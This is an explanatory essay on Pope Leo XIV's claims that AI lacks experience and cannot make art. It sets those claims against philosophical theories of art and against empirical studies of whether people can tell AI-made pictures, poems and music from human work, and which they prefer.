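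Leo's October version can be defended. If the spark is a sense of dignity that comes from living with limits, and if AI systems have no experiences, according to paragraph 99, then they have no such sense. But in May Leo described the spark as something that works of art keep alive in the people who see them, whereas in October he described it as something the maker has or lacks. A maker's lack of the spark doesn't imply that the work can't keep it alive in others. A machine-made image of a bombed town might still make somebody feel that the bombing was an outrage, and paragraph 122 doesn't rule that out.

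### How paragraph 99 became a claim about art

The triennial's organisers chose the quotation from paragraph 99. The Vatican's English announcement of August 2026 uses an ellipsis to omit the concession that AI may imitate "language, behavior and analytical skills", but it quotes the rest accurately, including the ending about human beings growing in wisdom. Some small variations in the press come from translation. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Vatican launches a three-year art programme for Catholic universities*, for example, AI systems "do not inhabit" the realm in which people become wise. The Italian text of the encyclical evidently uses that verb, which would explain why Spadaro quotes the English word "lack" and then discusses what it means "to inhabit".

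The reference to art in the quotation came from news coverage. In August, Smithsonian magazine wrote that Leo had pointed out the "moral and artistic limitations" of AI, although paragraphs 98 to 100 describe no artistic limitations. On 28 October, the line beneath Nayyar's headline summarized the Pope's message as being that AI models lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" necessary to create art. The words "necessary to create art" are outside the quotation marks, so the site did not misquote him, but a reader in a hurry would still attribute the whole sentence to him. Further down, the article quotes paragraph 99 correctly.

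The two versions support different conclusions. In the encyclical, Leo says that AI does not understand what it makes. To conclude from this that AI cannot make art, one must also believe that art requires its maker to understand it. Leo very likely believes this, judging by the October address, but he does not argue for it in paragraph 99.

### What he has left open

Leo has not ruled on artists who use AI as a tool. His phrase in October was "what a machine can generate", which clearly applies to someone who types a request and prints the first result. It is less clear what he would think of a painter who uses an image generator for rough sketches, or a film-maker who spends months selecting and reworking AI footage. He has not said how much of a work must be human, or that using AI disqualifies it as art.

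Pope Leo's more general statements suggest that he would tolerate a good deal of AI use in art. In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, he calls for "disarming" AI, and explains that this means freeing it from monopolies and the race for dominance, not rejecting technology. In paragraph 140, he recommends restraint in using AI. Spadaro notes that the French and Italian versions speak of fasting, which implies giving something up only for a time. He also writes warmly about Michelangelo Pistoletto, an Italian artist known for his mirror paintings, who talks of an "algorithmic spirituality" and wants to reconcile nature with technology. Spadaro would be unlikely to choose Pistoletto as an example if he thought the Pope had condemned AI in art.

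The texts also differ in authority. An encyclical is one of the most formal ways a pope teaches, while a speech at an audience carries much less weight. The "ontological difference" appears in the speech. Catholics should take it seriously as Leo's view, but it is not settled doctrine on the nature of art.

### Responses

AI researchers and their critics have argued mostly about paragraph 99, and mostly about consciousness. The disagreement was visible at the encyclical's launch, where Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican's invitation. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) agreed with Leo that AI systems remain mysterious even to the people who train them. He said that his team, which studies the inside of these models, keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror" joy,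 fear and grief, among others. The word "functionally" matters because a state can play the same role as grief in a system's behaviour without anybody feeling anything. Olah said he did not know what the findings meant and asked for further discernment.

Olah also described AI models as "made from us, from our words". Leo complained about this same fact when he wrote of masterpieces as training grounds, but Olah saw it as a kind of inheritance.

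Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Playing Both Sides of the AI Spirituality Debate* found his remarks in "stark contrast" to the Pope's. One well-connected figure in San Francisco's AI scene told Metz (2026) that the two men were "not in dialogue". The sharpest criticism came from Cameron Berg, who runs a non-profit that researches AI consciousness (Chicago's Morning Answer, *Cameron Berg*). His Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *Will the Pope Owe an Apology to AI?*, called paragraph 99 overconfident and objected that Leo offers no argument for it and ignores a growing body of research. Berg is right that Leo offers no argument, but Leo's conclusion could still be correct. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!* defends much the same conclusion about language models on secular and scientific grounds.

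Not all Catholic writers support the paragraph either. National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn't Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* supports Leo but accepts that the encyclical raises questions about consciousness that the Church can no longer avoid. Experience Machines' *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* points out that some Catholics already take the welfare of AI systems more seriously than Leo does. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, instead argued in Global Sisters Report that Leo's answer to what it means to be human amounts to "remain", which she finds too small for the Christian tradition.

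People who make or write about art have been more sympathetic. The painter Raúl Berzosa, whose portrait of Leo appears on a Vatican stamp, said in Catholic Connect's *Vatican Stamp Artist of Pope Leo XIV Reflects on Sacred Art* that AI "does not live what it depicts". This is almost exactly the idea in paragraph 99, applied to painting. He also complained that AI-generated religious pictures look alike, with the same dramatic lighting and flawless faces. In *Making All Things New*, a contributor to the Catholic literary magazine Dappled Things granted that a machine can "create" in a material sense, but not in a way that fulfills the purpose of creating, which includes what the work does for the person making it.

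Giuliano is warier of the Church's motives. Leo repeated Paul VI's "We need you" in October, but she recalls that Paul VI was uneasy about modern art that seemed to threaten the Church's idea of the human being. Leo has now offered artists an alliance "for safeguarding what is human", though some of them will have quite different ideas from his about what that is.

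## Can a machine make art?

On most theories of art, a person can make art with AI. It is less clear whether an AI system could make art by itself. Pope Leo's position is roughly that art has to express something its maker has lived through, so a system with no experiences cannot make any. If art is instead whatever the art world treats as art, some AI pictures already qualify, because galleries have shown them.

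### The Pope's argument, step by step

Leo has not set out a full argument, so the one below is reconstructed from his October speech, paragraph 99 of the encyclical and Antonio Spadaro's commentary.

1. A work of art expresses the lived experience of whoever made it.
2. AI systems have no lived experience.
3. When an AI system generates a picture, the system made it, and the person who asked for it did not.
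4. Therefore the picture is not art, however it looks.

Premise 1 comes mostly from Spadaro, who wrote that a work contains somebody's biography and wounds. Leo XIV came closest to this in the October speech when he said, in a remark about St Augustine, that authentic art is "animated" by the restlessness of a heart searching for truth. He also compared art to an antenna that picks up the great questions of the human heart. An antenna passes on signals from elsewhere, so the comparison would equally suit an artist who speaks for other people and one who draws on her own life.

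The word "authentic" causes a difficulty. If only authentic art has this restlessness, then some art lacks it and is still art. The argument would then show only that AI pictures are not authentic art, which is a weaker conclusion than Leo's.

Leo XIV states premise 2 flatly in paragraph 99. Nobody states premise 3, but Leo assumed it when he spoke of "what a machine can generate". It matters more than the other premises to artists who use AI, because they would say they made the picture themselves.

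None of the premises requires religious belief. Many secular people think that art expresses experience, and they can doubt that software has any because it has no body or nervous system. A Catholic may add that it has no soul. Premise 2 is therefore less certain for a secular reader, who has to treat it as a finding that new evidence could overturn. Religion matters more directly to the "spark". In paragraph 122, Leo says that accepting our limits opens us to recognising the face of God and of other people, and an atheist could agree only about the other people.

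### Art as expression

Leo Tolstoy gave premise 1 its classic form in *What Is Art?*, written in 1897. He defined art as a human activity in which one person consciously passes on feelings he has lived through, using words, colours, sounds or other outward signs, so that other people feel them too. For Tolstoy, a yawn that sets off other yawns is not art, because nobody means to share it. His example of art is the story told by a boy who has met a wolf. The boy describes the wood, his carefree mood and his distance from the animal, so that he relives his fear and his listeners feel it too. The story would still be art if he had invented the wolf, provided he had been afraid of wolves and wanted to pass on that fear.

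Tolstoy did not mind that the boy's encounter with the wolf was invented, so a chatbot's wolf story can't be dismissed just because the chatbot never met a wolf. But if paragraph 99 is right, nobody behind the chatbot's story was afraid. One could reply that the story carries the fear of the people whose stories the system trained on. Tolstoy would probably have answered that none of those people is passing that fear on.

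Tolstoy thought that real art gives us a joyful sense of union with its author. In a later chapter, he compared people who mistake the excitement of "counterfeits of art" for this feeling to the colour-blind. This feeling no longer looks like a reliable test. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), trained readers did no better than chance at telling a language model's poems from human ones. A reader might feel united with the author of a poem that no person wrote. Tolstoy's definition could survive this, but people would have to know where a work came from before they could apply it. He was also a severe judge, and later in the book he classed Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, the first of Leo's examples in paragraph 122, as bad art.

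In *The Principles of Art*, the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1938) thought that people find out what they feel by expressing it. A person starts with a vague agitation, able to say only that he feels something, and discovers what it is by putting it into words or paint. An artist therefore cannot plan the result, because he does not know what he was trying to express until the work is finished.

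Collingwood contrasted this with craft, in which the maker knows the intended effect in advance and chooses the means to produce it. A joiner makes a table to measurements that another table could share. Someone who wants to make an audience feel a standard emotion works similarly, and can do this reliably by using typical features, so that kings are very royal and soldiers very soldierly. Much everyday use of image generators is craft in this sense. A user who asks for a sad picture of an old man gets the features that usually make such pictures sad.

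Collingwood probably supports Leo better than Tolstoy does, because Leo's contrast between a search engine's indexing and an artist's inquiry is close to Collingwood's contrast between craft and art. Collingwood also argued against the view that identical words must be the same work. Discussing the monkey that types out Shakespeare by hitting keys at random, he mocked people who identify Shakespeare's works with a series of printed letters. In his view, an archaeologist who dug up the complete text but could not read English would not possess the plays.

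A single work can be both craft and art, however, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* explains. Collingwood also believed that a reader who understands a poem does much the same thing as the poet, expressing her own emotion in the poet's words once the poet has shown her how. There is no obvious reason she couldn't do this with a machine's words, if they happened to fit something she had been unable to say. She would then be the only one doing anything artistic, and the machine would have supplied her material.

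According to Collins, in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression*, definitions of art of this kind have largely fallen out of favour, although philosophers still argue about how music and other arts can be expressive. Premise 1 therefore needs a defence, and Leo has not offered one.

### Does the maker's intention matter?

In *The Intentional Fallacy*, first published in 1946, the American critics Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954) argued that readers should not judge a poem by what the poet meant to do. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows it, and if not, the critic has to look for evidence outside the poem. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, where we ask only that it work. They also thought readers should attribute a poem's feelings to its speaker, who may be nothing like the poet.

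A reader who agrees can call a machine's poem good without deciding whether the machine felt anything, because a poem's speaker can grieve even if its author does not. Premise 1 therefore has much less force in criticism.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's first axiom was that a poem does not come into existence by accident. They accepted that a designing intellect causes it, and cited a remark that the words come out of a head, not a hat. They did not defend this, presumably because nobody in 1946 disputed it. A language model's words are far from random, but perhaps no mind designed them. Wimsatt and Beardsley explain how to judge such a text, but they leave open whether it is a poem.

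### What the art world accepts

In 1964, Andy Warhol exhibited plywood copies of the cartons in which shops received Brillo soap pads. In *The Artworld*, Danto (1964) asked why these were art when the almost identical cartons in a supermarket stockroom were not. He answered that a theory of art makes the difference, along with enough knowledge of art history for people to apply it, and that neither can be seen by looking at the box. He did not think the difference was that Warhol's boxes were handmade. A man who carved every pebble in a heap of gravel might use his labour to justify the price, Danto wrote, but it would not explain what made the heap art.

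Danto also imagined two painters who decorate opposite walls of a science library, one with Newton's first law and the other with his third. The frescoes look exactly alike, each with a black horizontal line across a white ground. In the first, the line is the path of a single particle through empty space. In the second, it is the edge where two masses press against each other. They are different works because the second contains two bodies and the first contains none of that size.

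This supports Leo's idea that two things can look the same and differ in what they are. Danto compared the Brillo puzzle to the sacrament, in which Catholics believe that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ without looking any different. But Danto found the difference in theory and history, not in the maker's feelings. That makes it fairly easy for machine output to become art. Danto thought an artist could exhibit the factory's own cartons, which would add to the materials available to artists, as oil paint once did. An artist could do the same with an AI picture. Generated images that nobody has looked at would be more like the cartons in the stockroom, which are not art.

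George Dickie, another American philosopher, turned this approach into a definition. In the 1974 version, which *Solving Wollheim's Dilemma* quotes, a work of art "in the classificatory sense" is an artefact that somebody acting on behalf of the art world has put forward as a candidate for appreciation. "Classificatory" means that the thing can be terrible and still be art. By this test, an AI picture in a gallery is art. Dickie later revised the definition, and in 1984 he described an artist as a person who takes part with understanding in making the work. That would exclude an AI system, which Leo says does not understand what it produces, but a user who did understand could still qualify.

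Richard Wollheim, a British philosopher, objected that if the people who confer this status have good reasons, those reasons are what makes something art, and the conferring adds nothing. Without good reasons, it is hard to see why anyone else should care. Showing AI pictures in a gallery therefore does little to establish that they are art until the curator explains why they were worth showing.

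If Dickie was right, though, Leo was helping to decide whether machine output is art when he declined to count it, although he seems to have thought he was reporting a fact. The Holy See commissions art, so it is part of the art world.

### Judging the picture alone

Many people would rather judge the picture by itself. If it moves them or rewards their attention, they would call it art, and by that standard machine output could plainly count. *Creating a digital poet* offers some support for this view, since readers in the study found poems coherent and plausible without knowing who wrote them. According to the study, though, knowing the author may still change what a poem means to a reader.

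Defining art by its beauty or its effect on people would include too much. Hertzmann (2018), in *Can Computers Create Art?*, points out that the Grand Canyon can change a person's outlook and that honeycombs are beautiful, but we don't call either of them art. Tolstoy similarly objected that definitions based on pleasure would include conjuring tricks and gymnastics. In the 1980s, Beardsley avoided this problem by requiring that someone made the object intending to give it aesthetic interest. Under that definition, a machine's picture can be art only if a person intended it to have that interest, or if the machine itself can intend things.

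### Ted Chiang and the counting of choices

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a conclusion close to Leo's without any theology. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he makes two arguments that are easy to confuse.

Chiang's first argument is that art results from making many choices. A writer makes about ten thousand in a ten-thousand-word story, whereas someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The system has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. Chiang thinks the small choices matter as much as the large ones. He doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same. He says novelists often meet people who offer to share a great idea for a book in exchange for half the proceeds,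 as though writing the sentences were a chore.

Chiang's second argument is about communication. ChatGPT can produce the words "I'm happy to see you", but it is not happy and is not trying to tell anybody anything. A dog can be happy to see you and show it without words. When somebody sincerely apologises, it doesn't matter that millions of people have said sorry before. He thinks art is similar because it comes from one person's life and reaches another at a particular moment. This is a secular version of premise 1, and Chiang is as sure of premise 2 as Leo is.

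Chiang admits that the argument about choices does not rule out art made with AI. He says that a person with fine enough control over an image generator would deserve to be called an artist. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to get the twenty he exhibited at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang suspects that Miller was using the program for something it was not meant to do, since Miller could not get comparable results from later versions. The rest of his case is largely a prediction that companies will sell tools that demand little effort. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview after a talk at Princeton, Chiang allowed that writers might use language models to write about language models. He expected this to remain a niche, like scanography, art made with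 digital scanners.

Miller's figures also show how hard it is to count choices. He generated about 5,000 images for each one he exhibited, but picking one image out of 5,000 narrows the field only as much as answering twelve or thirteen yes-or-no questions. A good prompt may narrow it more. Neither figure includes the revisions he asked for along the way, which were probably the important part.

Most of the replies attacked the requirement that art involve a minimum number of choices. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, cites artists who deliberately gave up control. The Dada movement produced a famous collage by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they fell, Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at printing stones, and Vera Molnar used simple algorithms to place lines and colours. Critics once ridiculed Monet and Manet for paintings that seemed to need too little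 work. These are good counterexamples to that requirement, but they are less damaging to the claim that a person must be doing something on purpose, because each of these artists decided to use chance and had a reason. Wong agrees that AI programs lack intention and are not "quasi-artists", but thinks they can be a medium.

The literary critic Henry Oliver (2024) also thought AI was writing bad poetry, but in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* he doubted that the nature of the technology explained it. He found it mysterious that systems so capable at other tasks were so bad at poetry. His caution looks sensible now that trained readers have failed to pick out a model's poems.

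Chiang's second argument is harder to answer, but Wimsatt and Beardsley suggest a reply. They distinguished poems from practical messages, which succeed only if we correctly work out what the sender meant. An apology is a practical message, and it fails if it is insincere. If a novel is not a practical message, the comparison with apologies proves less than Chiang supposes.

### The person using the system

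Tim Boucher, who paints and also makes pictures with AI, calls Chiang's definition "pretty darn vague" in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*. His account of his own work complicates the definition further. When he makes a picture with AI, he says, he has to think about who is in it, their expressions, the weather, the camera's position and lens, and whether the colour suits the period. When a painting is going well, his sense of choosing seems to switch off, so he is more aware of making choices when he uses AI.

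Chiang could reply that a painter's choices are often unconscious, which he allows for in his essay. That is reasonable, but unconscious choices are very hard to count, and it is unclear why a painter's should matter when a neural network's do not. The likely answer is that the painter's choices belong to a person with a life and purposes, which is the second argument again.

Hertzmann thinks people make art using computers, so asking whether computers make art is usually the wrong question. He is a researcher at Adobe, which sells image software, though the essay gives his own opinion. His main precedent is photography. The painter Paul Delaroche reportedly declared painting dead in 1839, and many people held that a mechanical device could not produce art. No American museum held a photography exhibition until 1910. Sol LeWitt's wall drawings are a closer parallel to prompting. They exist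 as written instructions, which other people have continued to follow since his death, and we still credit LeWitt for the drawings.

Hertzmann's deeper reason is that art is something social agents do with one another, like giving presents, which people don't do with machines. By a social agent he means something with a status close to a person's, which deserves empathy and ethical consideration. On this view, a child's clumsy drawing is art, but a program's dazzling patterns are art only if a person used the program to make them. He and Leo agree that software is not an artist, but they disagree about premise 3. Hertzmann would say that Leo has compared artists with their tools and left out the people who use the tools.

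But Hertzmann wrote his essay in 2018, when making pictures with neural networks took a lot of work. He quotes Helena Sarin, an artist who supplied the network with her own sketches and then kept adjusting it. He expected computer art to keep requiring considerable time and effort for the foreseeable future. Today a person can type one line and accept the first picture. Calling that person the artist is much less convincing, and Chiang's argument is stronger on this point.

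In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) offers a more exact test: a person's reasons have to shape the work as it develops. She must be able to form and change those reasons along the way, think about them, and see them affect what comes next. She must also be able to refuse the system's default direction and send the work elsewhere. A system may have learned that she usually likes blue without learning why blue is right for this picture. It does not matter how many steps she carries out, who had the first idea or who made the final selection. Somebody could write dozens of prompts and choose the final version while only picking from what the system offered.

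Cao adapts this test from "meaningful human control", an idea that first became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. The test also resembles Collingwood's account of expression, because in both the artist may not know what she is aiming for until she has worked for some time. Cao claims that failing the test is a serious problem, but not that passing it is enough to make someone an author.

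People who make images for a living disagree about where the artist's idea enters work made with a machine. In *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026), a study of academic artists' and content creators' views on authorship, one content creator thought that the prompt contained the artist's idea. Another thought that every adjustment, every selection and the decision to stop also conveyed it. One academic artist disagreed with both and said that the concept went beyond any act of operating the machine.

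### The system as author

A system could be creative without being an author. On a common definition, a creative product is original and valuable, and AI output can be both. Cao accepts this but treats whether a creative agent made the work as a separate question. *Creating a digital poet* reports that a consistent voice emerged as people worked with the model. Scholars often treat a consistent voice as evidence that one poet wrote a group of anonymous poems, so they would need a reason to treat the model differently. The study suggests one, since it describes originality as moving towards the people who select the output and design the interaction.

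The best argument for a machine author is probably by elimination. A user who typed one line did not decide how the light falls in the picture. The engineers who built the system have never seen the picture, and neither have the painters whose work was in the training data. If the picture must have an author, only the system is left. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) describes a 2023 proposal by the legal scholars Abbott and Rothman to credit AI as the author while a person or company holds the legal title, partly to avoid elaborate fictions about who created the work. The paper also gives the opposing view of Carys Craig and Ian Kerr, who call the "AI author" a category mistake because authorship is a way for people to communicate and relate to one another.

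But a work may have no author. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports that some philosophers take this view of AI output, while others suggest that the user and the system share authorship. The paper finds a tension in the second view, because its supporters tend to say that the system only seems to meet the conditions for authorship, yet still call it a co-author, a role we also normally reserve for people. Calling the picture authorless avoids this tension and also answers the argument by elimination.

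Cao treats authorship as a position of accountability, which gives the Pope an argument he has not used. Paragraph 99 says that AI systems do not bear responsibility for consequences. If an author is someone who can answer for the work, a system that cannot do so is not an author, whether or not it has experiences. This argument works well for novels and journalism but less well for art in general, because we count a four-year-old's drawings as art even though she can take little responsibility for them.

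### What if AI systems do have experiences?

Researchers disagree about whether premise 2 is true. Some philosophers and scientists think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, in which case software could have it. Others think it depends on a living body, and that a computer could simulate feelings without having any, just as it can simulate a storm without producing rain. Chatbots' statements about themselves are very weak evidence, because chatbots learned to talk about feelings from people. Chris Olah's findings about the inside of these models don't settle the question either.

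Suppose premise 2 is false. Hertzmann thinks that an AI with human-level intelligence and consciousness could, by definition, make art, although in 2018 he regarded this as science fiction. On an expression theory, the system would need to have the experience that the work expresses, not just any experience. A model might feel something while processing text and still feel nothing like the grief in the elegy it was writing. Collingwood similarly thought that real tears did not make an actress good. She had to make clear, to herself and the audience, what the tears were about.

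If nobody knows whether premise 2 is true, nobody can be sure of Leo's conclusion that human art and machine output differ ontologically. Leo could still make the weaker claim that we have no good reason to think these systems feel anything, which many secular readers would accept. Danto's view would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on the maker's feelings.

Hertzmann warned that calling software an artist would mislead people into attributing feelings to it. If the software did have feelings, it would be a mistake to deny them, and we would owe it moral consideration as well as credit for its art.

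### One picture, three origins

Suppose three image files are identical in every pixel, and each shows a charcoal-style picture of an empty chair beside a kitchen window.

Paul needed something for a condolence card. He typed one line into an image generator and took the first result.

Marta's mother has died. Marta trained a model on her own drawings of her mother's kitchen and spent months making hundreds of selections from its pictures. At first the pictures showed her mother sitting in a chair. Halfway through, Marta noticed that she kept going back to the few where the chair was empty, so she took the figure out and started again.

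The third file comes from a program that chooses its own subjects from the news. It generated a batch of pictures, selected this one, titled it and posted it online without anybody checking.

| Theory | Paul | Marta | The program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstoy | Probably not, unless he is passing on a grief of his own | Art, if viewers catch her feeling | Not art, unless it has feelings to hand on |
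| Collingwood | Craft, since he knew the effect he wanted | Art, since she found out what she felt | Not art, unless it is exploring its own emotions |
| Wimsatt and Beardsley | As good as the other two | As good as the other two | As good, but they assumed a designing mind |
| Danto | Not as a card, though an artist could use it in a work | Art | Art only if somebody brings it into the art world |
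| Dickie, 1974 | Art once somebody from the art world presents it | The same | The same |
| Judging the picture alone | Art if it rewards looking | The same | The same |
| Chiang | Not art, too few choices | Probably art | Not art, no intention to communicate |
| Hertzmann | Paul is the author, if anyone is | Marta is the artist | The program's builder is the artist |
| Cao | Paul's reasons hardly shaped it | Marta passes the test | No user's reasons shaped it |

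For Danto, these could be three different works, like the two frescoes. Marta's picture shows her mother's chair and is about her mother, who is not there, while the chair in Paul's picture belongs to nobody.

Chiang and Cao agree about Marta, but they would disagree if she had made just as many selections by keeping whichever picture looked nicest each time. Chiang might still be impressed by the number of choices, while Cao would want to know whether she ever had a reason to turn the work in a new direction. Her decision to remove her mother from the chair matters more than the hundreds of selections.

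The program resembles Hertzmann's imagined Intent Machine, which would generate its own themes and hire people online to help carry them out. He expected gallery visitors to credit whoever built it and to see the whole thing as a work about computer-generated art. That is plausible if the builder is an artist with a point to make, but much less so if a company released a general-purpose system and a customer left it running. In that case, it seems more accurate to say the picture has no author.

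Marta's picture is the difficult case for Leo. He defined machine output as what a machine calculates from "millions of images created by others", but her model learned from her own drawings. His definition may still partly fit, because artists who train a model on a few hundred drawings usually start with one already trained on other people's images. Even so, her experience shaped the picture, as premise 1 requires, so Leo could exclude it only by insisting on premise 3 and saying that the machine made it. He would have little reason to do that, since he praises art for searching and for coming out of human loss, and Marta's picture does both.

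## Can people tell AI art from human art, and which do they prefer?

Most people are poor at telling AI pictures, poems and songs from human ones, although professional artists do better. When people don't know who made a work, they often like AI works as much as human ones, or more. They usually rate the same work lower if they believe an AI made it.

These findings couldn't refute Pope Leo's October claim, which is about what art and machine output are, not how they look. They are more of a problem for his practical aim of distinguishing the two, which he called urgent in the same speech. If people can't tell them apart by looking, they have to rely on somebody telling them, and the clear labels he asked for in January would help.

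A successful test wouldn't prove him right either. In *Detecting AI-generated Artwork*, Li and Stamp (2025) trained software to sort baroque, cubist and expressionist pictures into human and AI work, and it was right 97.6% of the time. AI pictures evidently contain traces that most viewers miss. But those traces may not be the difference he has in mind, just as the paper that gives away a forged banknote is not what makes it a forgery.

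### What each kind of experiment measures

In a detection test, people see or hear a work and say whether a human or an AI made it. Guessing gets 50% right. The test measures whether the work contains clues that people can use, not how good it is. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that such tests confuse the two and reward imitation. A program with a strange new style might fail a test that a program that only produced passable imitations of Monet would pass.

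In a blind rating, people say how much they like works without knowing who made them. This measures the appeal of the works themselves, but the result depends heavily on which works the researchers chose. A dull human landscape could easily lose to the best of a thousand AI images.

In label-swapping experiments, people rate the same work but are told different things about who made it, so any difference in the ratings must come from what they believe about its maker. Music researchers may inform listeners about the composer, leave them uninformed or deliberately mislead them, according to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025). Manav Raj, who has run some of the largest label experiments on fiction, stressed in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that these experiments don't measure the quality of AI writing, because every reader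 got the same text.

Many of these studies report Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages, or between an average and chance, divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Detecting AI pictures

In autumn 2024, the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a public test that asked readers to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. Image generators had made 26 of them, and the other 24 were respected works by people, including Renaissance paintings and recent digital art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants, who got 60.6% right on average. They mistook 42% of the AI pictures for human work and recognised only 63% of the human ones. Even when they named the picture they were surest a human had made, they chose an AI picture 30% of the time.

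van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with imitations from DALL-E 2. They told 137 Australian students that one picture in each pair was by AI and asked them to find it. The students did better than chance, but only slightly (*d* = 0.31).

Newer generators may have removed even this small advantage. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and showed each beside a human one. More than 240 people tried to pick the AI painting, and their pay depended on their accuracy. For most of the paintings, they did no better than chance.

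People's difficulty in recognizing AI paintings does not extend to photographic portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2% when they sorted real photographs of faces from portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both newer than DALL-E 2. A likely reason is that a painter may smudge a hand or flatten a face on purpose, while the same distortion in a photograph looks like an error.

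### Do artists do better?

People with art training are better at telling AI art from human art, but how much better varies a lot between studies. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) compared 180 online workers with more than 4,000 professional artists and 13 expert artists experienced in identifying AI images. The online workers generally couldn't tell the difference. The professionals did much better on average, and the experts did better still. *Judging AI-generated paintings* also reports significant differences between people with different levels of art education.

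The advantage was smaller in the blog test, where people who described art as their job or greatest passion got 66.9% right, compared with 59.0% for those who knew almost nothing about it. Among the Australian students, interest in art and knowledge of its history made no reliable difference, but few of them knew much art history.

Trained viewers seem to look at how a picture is made. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, an artist finds arches that trail off and ornament that sets up a rhythm and then breaks it in an AI picture of a decorated doorway. The artist says human artists "get vague" when they don't know what the details should be, whereas the AI picture is full of precise detail that makes no sense. Experts consulted for *How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?* found the AI program Midjourney's imitations of historical styles convincing at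 first, but on closer inspection they noticed overly symmetrical compositions, blurred areas with sharp outlines, and prominent brushstrokes with no real relief.

Other viewers may be looking for the wrong features. According to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, people tend to assume that AI art is abstract, with regular shapes and artificial colours. This might once have been a reasonable guess, but current generators can imitate almost any style.

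*Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* found some sign that highly empathetic people are more sensitive than others to the difference between AI and human art, but even they could not identify the pictures at a rate above chance.

### Poems and songs

Untrained readers did slightly worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. In an experiment Porter and Machery published in 2024, people read five poems by human poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the styles of other poets. Chen and colleagues' reanalysis found that the 230 readers who had to guess whether each poem was by a human or AI were right 47.3% of the time. They judged 61% of the AI poems to be human, but only 55% of the human ones.

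ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model when that experiment was published, so newer models had little room to improve on this measure. The trained readers in *Creating a digital poet* also did no better than chance, which suggests that the earlier result was not simply due to readers' inexperience.

The results for music depend on the generator. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) played one human song and one AI song to listeners who included volunteers from a Brazilian university and paid online workers. When the songs were paired at random, listeners could only guess which was which. In *MuSpike* (2025), listeners were right 66.8% of the time and rated the human pieces higher. The AI pieces came from experimental models based on spiking neural networks, which imitate the electrical pulses of brain cells. These models were probably much weaker than commercial song generators.

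### Which do people like when nobody tells them?

van Hees and colleagues showed their 50 pairs to another 127 students, who did not know that any of the pictures were by AI, and asked which one they preferred. They chose the AI picture more often (*d* = 0.48). The pairs in which the AI picture was most popular also tended to be the ones in which the other students had found it most easily. Some quality of the AI pictures apparently made them both attractive and recognisable. The researchers checked brightness, contrast and visual complexity, and none of these explained it. The painter Raúl Berzosa's complaint about dramatic lighting and flawless faces would fit, though nobody in the study tested it.

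In most other blind comparisons of pictures and poems, people also preferred the AI work, by varying amounts. In the blog test, AI made 52% of the pictures but 56% of people's favourites, and six of the ten most popular. Porter and Machery's readers rated the quality of the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average, and that of the human poems, which included some by Shakespeare, 4.18.

In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues found that people preferred human pictures when they compared them directly with AI pictures. They suggest that differences in design may explain why studies disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, since van Hees and colleagues also used direct comparisons and got the opposite result. The choice of pictures probably matters at least as much.

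For fiction, the answer depends on who is reading and how the AI was trained. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. 28 readers with creative writing degrees and 516 other college-educated readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

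At first, the trained readers preferred the human passages by a factor of six for style and eight for quality. The general readers had no preference on style but thought the AI passages were better written. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. After that, both groups tended to prefer the AI passages. The trained readers had an estimated 74% chance of choosing them for style and 58% for quality, compared with 80% and 70% for the general readers.

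A program for detecting AI text caught 97% of the original AI passages but only 3% of those from the retrained models, partly because the retrained models used fewer of the clichés that had put the trained readers off. Each of their passages imitates a single writer, which Ted Chiang would call derivative, but the human writers were given the same task. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, so their preference for AI is an average of very different tastes.

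### People assume that what they like is human

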